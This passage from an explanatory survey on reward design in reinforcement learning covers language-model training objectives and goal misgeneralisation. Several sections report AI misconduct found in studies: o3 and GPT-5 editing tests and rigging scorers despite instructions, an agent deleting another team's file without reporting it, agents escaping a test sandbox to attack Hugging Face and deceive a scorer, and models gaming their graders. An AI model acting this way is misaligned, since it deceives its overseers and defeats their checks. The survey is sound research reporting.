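A designer can make the agent uncertain about the reward instead of limiting how hard it optimises. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. As *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains, it infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write this proxy for the environments she had in mind, and assigns each a probability.

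For example, suppose the designer of the corridor with a prize at the right-hand exit chose a penalty of 0.1 per move with five cells in mind. In a corridor of that length, the best policy is the same with or without the penalty, so a designer who intended either reward could have written the one with the penalty. Now suppose the agent starts next to the left exit of a longer corridor, nine moves from the prize.

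| Intended reward | Walk to the prize | Leave by the left exit |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and toll of 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Prize only | 0.43 | 0 |

An agent that takes the toll literally leaves. An agent that treats the two intentions as equally likely walks, because its average return is 0.12 from walking and −0.05 from leaving. But an agent that guards against the worst case leaves, because the worst return is −0.10 from leaving and −0.18 from walking. Even when an agent treats the reward as uncertain, its choice depends on how it handles that uncertainty, and the cautious choice may be the one the designer would have disliked.

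*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method as risk-averse in unfamiliar situations and reports that it reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. According to Pan and colleagues, these experiments included a ten-by-ten grid in which a sensor gave a wrong reading at test time. The survey adds that the agent can ask the designer about the states it is least sure of; one question would be enough in the corridor.

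The method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the right one, and a model of how designers write rewards, usually one in which the written reward works in the designer's own environments. Many of the rewards in the experiment by Booth and colleagues worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. The method could help with those rewards if it were given the layout the designer had in mind, but a reward that already failed in that layout would mislead it.

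*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead of finding a single formula that works in all of them. It then treats these rewards as evidence about one common reward.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

A designer who can't write a good reward can learn one from people's choices. The main limit, shown by the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, is that the learned reward becomes unreliable as the agent moves away from the answers that people compared. Collecting new comparisons during training helps. If the designer retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

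Combining several reward models can also help. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions that Ramé and colleagues reduced reward hacking in tests by averaging the models' parameters to smooth out their individual errors.

More data can't solve every problem, because people may disagree in a way that no single reward can represent. Suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Reward models usually turn the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. To match these preferences, A's score would have to be log 2 higher than B's, B's log 2 higher than C's, and C's log 2 higher than A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

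*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A crude model treats some different answers as identical, which loses information but also hides some of the preference cycles. A more detailed model tells those answers apart, so it has to fit preferences that no set of scores can match. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

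## Rewards in the training of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. Since the state already contains the whole history, a reward that depends on the entire answer is still Markov, so the memory problem in the coloured-lights example doesn't arise. The model also starts out able to solve some problems, so it can often learn from a reward for success alone, which the Lego-stacking arm could not do. Developers still have to decide what earns the reward, and how to combine results from thousands of different problems.

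### Human comparisons and automatic checks

One source of reward is a model trained on human comparisons, like the one behind the simulated backflip. It gives two answers to the same prompt, A and B, the scores a and b, and developers usually train it so that the formula

probability that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

fits the choices people made. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

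The score therefore measures which answer people are likely to prefer. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the probability that people prefer one answer to another, so comparisons alone cannot show whether even the better answer is good. The score also leaves out whatever people fail to notice, such as an invented reference in a fluent essay. It is also subject to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Its great advantage is that it works for tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a letter of condolence.

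The other source of reward is an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, attribute the growing use of such checks to the limits of human data and to reward hacking when the signal is subjective.

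When a check compares only the final answer, a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earns the full reward. If the tests for a prime-number function try only 7 and 8, a function that calls every odd number prime will pass. Tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

### Different objectives with a perfect check

Suppose that the check never makes a mistake, and let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem in one try. The usual objective is the average of p over all the training problems. A developer could instead maximise the average of log p, or of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds:

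pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training follows the gradient, the direction in the model's parameters that raises the objective fastest. Each problem contributes the gradient of its success probability p, multiplied by the derivative of the objective with respect to p. This multiplier is 1 for average success, 1/p for log p and k(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k.

The table also includes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that has the model try each problem several times. It subtracts the mean reward of those tries from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

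| Chance of success p | Average success | GRPO | pass@8 | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

Training for pass@8 gives almost no weight to problems the model solves half the time. *RSPO* (2025) explains that there is little left to gain on these problems, because at p = 0.5 the chance of failing ten times in a row is already below 1 in 1,000. Oddly, GRPO's weight rises again for problems the model has nearly mastered.

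A model that solved every problem would be the best under all these objectives. But they can favor different updates when improving a model on one problem makes it worse on another. Suppose an update raises the model's success on a hard problem from 10% to 12% and lowers its success on an easy one from 90% to 85%. Average success falls from 50% to 48.5%, so the update is worse under the ordinary training objective. But average pass@8 rises from 78% to 82%, and the average of log p rises too.

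Skalse and Abate's theorem about several objectives applies here if we treat the success rate on each problem as a separate objective. Average success is a fixed weighted sum of these rates. Pass@8 and log p are not, so no fixed reward for single answers would rank all models as either of them does. A reward for groups of eight answers can express pass@8, but expressing log p would require groups of unlimited size.

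The best objective depends on how people will use the model. If a program can test eight answers and keep one that works, pass@8 is the objective that matters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that many users have no reliable way to check answers, or can't generate several because of the time and cost. A single answer that is usually right may be more useful to them than eight answers of which one is right.

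### Training for several tries

Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 for success in one try and for success in eight, then measured its accuracy on problems it had not seen. The puzzles in the last row come from the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, where the model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

| Task | One try: trained for 1 | One try: trained for 8 | 16 tries: trained for 1 | 16 tries: trained for 8 |
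|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **22.2%** | 20.7% | 42.6% | **48.4%** |
| Coding | **37.7%** | 35.8% | 61.0% | **71.9%** |
| Grid puzzles | 2.0% | **26.7%** | 8.2% | **44.5%** |

In mathematics and coding, training for eight tries lowered accuracy on a single try by up to two points but raised it over 16 tries by 6 to 11 points. On the puzzles, however, ordinary training had stalled. The model trained for one try solved only 12% of the training puzzles at any point in its training, compared with 84% for the model trained for eight. The researchers think that training for several tries helped the model explore. On hard problems, then, the best training objective may differ from the one that matters in use.

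In one experiment, a model was trained to do well over eight tries for the first 1,500 steps, and on a single try after that. It did better over several tries and no worse on a single one.

Training for the best of several tries also encourages risk-taking. In a toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis, the reward rises steadily up to an edge and is zero beyond it, and the agent's aim is slightly random. With more tries, the best place to aim moves closer to the edge, because only the best result counts. Maximising CVaR has the opposite effect, because it counts only the worst results.

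Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss on single tries to interference between problems. The single-try and pass@k objectives never conflict on any one problem, because the pass@k weight is never negative. But all problems share the same parameters, so learning to solve one can make the model worse at another. If the hard problems are the ones that interfere, giving them more weight, as pass@k does, lowers average accuracy.

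To test this, they trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters for pass@8, repeating the run five times. After 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while accuracy on a single try fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, but in opposing directions from the first checkpoint (step 125) onward.

In another of their tests, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones and reversed the direction of the update. This test was more extreme than ordinary training because the researchers had removed all problems of medium difficulty.

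### Training on the logarithm of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that log p is the natural objective for tasks with a right answer, since ordinary supervised training also maximises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The logarithm is a mixture of pass@k for every k:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power of 1 − p is the chance that this many tries all fail. Average success corresponds to the first term alone.

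The method, called MaxRL, needs only a small change to the usual calculation. The model tries each problem N times, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The ordinary method divides the total update by N, whereas MaxRL divides it by the number of successes. If one try in 16 succeeds, that success counts 16 times as much as usual. With N tries, the objective includes only the first N terms of the series, so for a problem with p = 1% and 16 tries the weight is about 15, well short of the 100 in the table. More tries bring the objective closer to log p, while in the ordinary method they only reduce noise.

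MaxRL did better than the standard methods in the paper's experiments. On computer-generated mazes, a small model trained using MaxRL with 4 tries per maze beat one trained to maximise average success with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, the standard methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

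The researchers also trained two larger models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and compared MaxRL with GRPO on four mathematics tests. MaxRL was at least as accurate as GRPO on a single try. In seven of the eight comparisons, it also did better than both GRPO and the original model over many tries. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL.

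*ANCORA* (2026) uses the same weighting in a different system, but its early informal runs showed no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting.

A larger comparison by Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Don't Let Gains FADE*, suggests that no fixed weighting is best throughout training. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Correct answers tend to resemble each other, so reinforcing them strongly made the models' answers less varied. Penalising failures strongly gave fast early progress but later reduced variety too. Hard problems gave more informative but noisier updates. The researchers' method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached its peak accuracy sooner than the best fixed weighting at both model sizes.

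All these arguments depend on a reward of 1 meaning success. If the check has a loophole, a weight that favours hard problems could make the model more likely to exploit it. Suppose a model can't solve a problem correctly but finds the loophole by chance once in 16 tries. MaxRL would then reinforce the loophole 16 times as strongly as ordinary training would.

### How often models cheat

The most direct way to look for reward hacking in a trained model is to give it a graded task and see whether it games the grade. The model gets no reward during such a test, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, so cheating there is evidence of a habit it learned in training. (Whether the model wants reward is a separate question.)

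METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference is partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. In some runs o3 returned a correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and in others it changed the scoring code so that any answer would pass.

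These figures may be too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on runs by an older model, each missed cases that the other had found.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid most of the difficulty of detecting cheating by using tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, a test might require a function to report that 7 is not prime. Models are told to prioritize the specification and not to change the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

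When a single expected test result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involves large software projects, but only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems. A model might treat one odd test as a correction to the specification, so Zhong and colleagues also made versions with two tests that contradict each other. GPT-5 still passed 54% of these versions of the SWE-bench tasks.

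Some models cheated by editing the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, gave different answers to repeated calls, or made any comparison come out as equal. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

These rates are evidence of what a model does when it can't find an honest solution. Most real tasks have one, so the rates don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work.

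Cheating was still common in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 475 times, tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the behaviour to training methods.

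The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
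| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little, but these margins can't explain the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked models. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

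Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than ImpossibleBench does. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. The agent completed the stated task but failed the true objective, even though it did not tamper with a score. Because the definitions and tasks differ, the drop from 76% in one test to 0.8% in another does not establish a trend.

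### What reduces cheating

METR tried adding instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. With 20 runs per instruction on a single task, METR could have missed a moderate effect, but it would have noticed if an instruction had stopped the cheating.

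Zhong and colleagues got much better results than METR on their short problems. With looser prompts, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the tasks with contradictory tests. With a stricter prompt to stop and explain if a test was flawed, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, it fell from above 85% to 33%. These results probably differ from METR's partly because the stricter prompt gave the models an acceptable alternative to cheating. On the large software projects, however, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

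When models could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests without changing them preserved their performance but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing the tests.

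There is also some evidence that newer models cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, and the newer Claude models in ImpossibleBench cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why a low rate may not settle the matter

METR warns that training against detected cheating may teach a model to cheat less visibly. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors that read transcripts. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. For example, if a developer gave a reward of 1 for undetected cheating and −1 for detected cheating, cheating would earn an average of −0.76 at a detection rate of 88%, so the model would learn to avoid it. At a detection rate of 42%, cheating would earn an average of 0.16, which is more than an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success would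 earn.

METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring program, so that cheating earns no reward. This takes more work than adding a penalty, and it fixes only the loopholes that somebody notices. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately builds loopholes into tasks so that a program can reliably detect when a model uses one. The benchmark also tests whether warning a model about some loopholes stops it from using others that the warning doesn't mention.

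METR's larger worry is that training with a flawed reward favours less scrupulous models, because they collect rewards that a model that always respects the developer's intentions would pass up. METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless in itself, because it was easy to spot and the model described it openly. But o3 did not seem to have misunderstood the task. After it had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The agent in CoastRunners had no information about its designers' intentions, so its circling was much weaker evidence that better understanding would not solve the problem.

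Some evidence suggests that cheating spreads beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat during training. He also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

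Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing another agent's attempt. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier attempts to copy, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% for agents that had not.

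An agent might reasonably take an accepted cheat as a sign that the person in charge does not mind, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. A developer who runs many agents together may therefore need to remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

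## A correct reward and the wrong learned behaviour

A reward with no loopholes does not guarantee the behaviour the designer wants. The reward affects an agent only through training, where it determines which behaviours become more likely. After training, the agent acts on what it has learned, often without receiving any reward. Even if the reward is correct, training may fail to find a good policy, or it may find a policy that earns full reward in training but pursues a different goal in other situations.

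### A trading game with a known solution

When a trading agent does badly, it is usually hard to tell whether the reward or the training is to blame, because nobody knows the best policy. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by using a game that Álvaro Cartea and two colleagues had already solved exactly.

In this game, a broker fills orders from an informed trader, who has private information about future prices, and from uninformed clients, whose orders arrive at random. These orders leave the broker with unwanted inventory, which it reduces by trading in the open market. Trading faster costs more but reduces the broker's exposure to price changes. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's inventory and the current flow of uninformed orders, with weights that change over time.

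Wong and Campajola trained PPO agents to play the broker, five of each type for 4 million steps each. They derived the reward from the broker's objective and checked that the rewards add up, on average, to exactly that objective. Trading speeds could range from −100 to 100. The table shows the results when the agents could see everything relevant.

| Broker | Average payoff | Root-mean-square error in trading speed |
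|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.13 | 0 |
| PPO, network without memory | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| PPO, network with memory | −39.19 | 31.3 |

In an easier version with no uninformed clients, the agents without memory came much closer, with an error of 5.5.

The networks were probably capable of doing better. When Wong and Campajola trained the memoryless network to copy the correct actions directly, its error fell to about 2. They tested this only in the easier version of the game, but the solution to the full game has the same form with one extra term.

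They suspect that part of the trouble lies in the critic, a second network that PPO uses to estimate the return from each state. In each of 120 situations, they picked two possible trading speeds and ran repeated simulations to estimate which was better. The critic ranked the two speeds correctly 51.7% of the time, about the same as chance. It could tell good situations from bad ones, but each action is only one of 5,000 in a run, so the critic's errors can easily obscure a single action's effect on the total.

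Potential-based shaping did not reliably help, even with the ideal potential, which is the exact value of each state. The mean payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. The shaping bonuses also made the rewards noisier.

Giving the agent an exact solution to start from helped most. Wong and Campajola took the exact policy for one level of trading costs, halved the costs, and let PPO learn a correction to that policy. All five agents improved on the old policy, but their average payoff rose only from 0.296 to 0.302, closing 2.22% of the gap to the best possible payoff of 0.530. When costs stayed the same or rose by half, PPO made no reliable improvement.

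The study covers one algorithm with small networks, and 4 million steps amount to only 800 complete runs of the game. Longer training might have helped, although Wong and Campajola note that PPO's performance can get worse late in training. Their results still make the earlier comparisons of trading rewards harder to interpret, because a reward can look bad when the agents have simply failed to maximise it.

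### When the coin moves

An agent can also do very well in training but learn the wrong goal, like the corridor agent that keeps heading right even after the prize has moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in neural networks. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that simply acts incompetently in the new environment has a different and usually less dangerous problem.

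Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

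A simple success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward could not have prevented this. Suppose one designer rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the right-hand end.

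| Level | Behaviour | Reward for the coin | Reward for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the end | Run to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training: coin at the end | Get stuck halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Test: coin halfway | Jump over it and run to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Test: coin halfway | Stop at the coin | 10 | 0 |

The two rewards have the same value at every step of training, and that value is all PPO uses about the reward to update the network. If both designers start from the same network and the same random numbers, they get exactly the same agent. When the coin moves, at most one of them can get what they wanted. Which one depends on which behaviour is easier for the network to learn, and running right is apparently easier than recognising a coin.

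The designer can fix this by changing the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about half the time, it loses only about 1% of its reward in such training, so even a slight penalty for the wrong goal can be enough. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level found coins anywhere.

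More variety does not always work so quickly. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. They still relied on the location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a moderately large area around the corner.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how hard it is to predict what an agent will learn. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. In another experiment, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

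Another remedy changes what training maximises. Ordinary training maximises the average return over all levels, so a level that almost never occurs has almost no influence. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000, an agent that always runs right is within 0.01% of the best possible average, but it may get no reward on that level. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. A minimax-regret method tries to minimise the largest regret on any level, however rare that level is.

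*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average return, but not training that approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the minimax policy. The approach also requires a training system that can produce the unusual levels, so its designers have to anticipate variations such as moving the coin.

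### Whether agents pursue the reward itself

The goal of getting reward agrees with the reward in every training environment, wherever the coin is. Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce agents with this goal, although people sometimes assume it does.

Turner notes that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the training algorithm makes actions that led to a high return more likely. The algorithm uses the reward to calculate this update, but the agent may never observe it. Suppose a robot picks up some litter and the algorithm registers a reward. The update strengthens whatever computations in the network led to that action, perhaps "if there is litter ahead, grab it". It does not add a desire for reward unless the network was already computing something like "this will get me reward". Langosco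 and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them wanting food and love.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. The CoinRun agent is not a reward optimizer in this sense, since it ran past the reward.

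One objection is that the argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a planning agent predicts the total reward that would follow from each action and picks the action with the highest total. Turner's essay is explicitly limited to methods that do not plan this way, but a network trained by one of those methods might still learn to plan.

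A planning agent pursues the reward it predicts, and the prediction can be wrong. The critic in CoinRun gave high values to the wall at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so an agent that planned using those values would have gone to the wall.

Language models raise a more serious difficulty, because they learn about reward, graders and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and this raises its score, training will strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still thinks ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In Turner's view, the cheating seen so far mostly involves finding unintended solutions to tasks, which doesn't require the model to pursue reward. Turner also points to an Anthropic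 experiment in which a model that could modify its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Some models reason about their graders, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call "metagaming" in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI reports on its page about the work that, by the end of capabilities training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

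### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this with CoinRun and separate the two goals by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

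The researchers gave a coding task to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
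|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it trained on the documents, so the main effect of that training was to make it honest when it believed honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of o3's training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on average over 14 tests, but weaker or uncertain on some. In a separate comparison, training another model to cheat on tests raised the grader's influence on its coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

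To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think they had not trained this model thoroughly enough. The method may also have some bias towards the grader, but that would not easily explain why the effect grew during o3's training.

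These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about its grader. They do not quite show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also completed the task. In one transcript that comes closer, the model ignored a user's request for an odd number because it had seen that the grader would reward an even one, though the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration. On tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. Turner's published prediction sets a threshold of more than 70% of choices and also requires attempts to interfere with the reward signal itself.

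### Different motives with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, argues that training favours any motive that leads to high-scoring behaviour. A coding model might want reward for its own sake. It might want something else in the long run, such as power, and seek high scores so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have a collection of habits that together happen to score well. All three could earn the same reward, as the two goals in CoinRun did, so the reward cannot determine which develops.

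Other influences may determine which motive the model learns, such as what it learned from text before reinforcement learning, or how simple each motive is for a network to represent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests that training may favour reward-seeking because it is a single goal that works in every environment and needs no further reasoning about why to score well, but says this outcome is far from certain. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the original model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

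A model's goal matters when circumstances change. A model that pursues reward may behave well only when there are signs that it is being graded, and a model that aims for power may wait to take it until nobody can stop it. A model that has learned a collection of habits is harder to predict, but many of those habits would probably persist.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, argues that much of the misbehaviour people see in everyday use consists of such habits, or "reward-instilled reflexes", as opposed to "flexible reward-pursuit". A model may keep exaggerating its success after the user has made clear that they dislike it. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, it should adapt. A researcher who works on reward-seeking objected in the comments that models really do adapt to what they think the grader wants,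 and cited the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. nostalgebraist replied that this was already common ground, and that the post was about how behaviour differs between contexts.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so the same model could pursue reward in coding tests and act out of habit in conversation. Turner is right that training an agent with reinforcement learning does not by itself show that it wants reward. But for language models, researchers now have to settle the question by experimenting on particular models, and some results point towards reward-seeking.

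### Describing a goal and having one

None of this counts against the reward hypothesis, the claim that a reward can describe any goal. In CoinRun, the reward of 10 for touching the coin correctly described the designer's goal, but the agents still learned to run right. Even if every trained agent pursued reward as its goal, that would not show that every goal can be written as a reward.

The reward hypothesis can also apply to the goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation partly by whether some other reward explains the agent's behaviour better than the assumption that it has no goal. In a small grid, they compared simulated paths that reliably led to the prize's old position with paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. Their method estimated a 0.9999 probability that the first kind came from an agent with a goal, and a 0.07 probability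 for the second.

The CoinRun agent behaves much as if it were rewarded for reaching the right-hand end of a level. But its policy, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward, learned different goals from the same correct reward. When the agent was allowed to pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.
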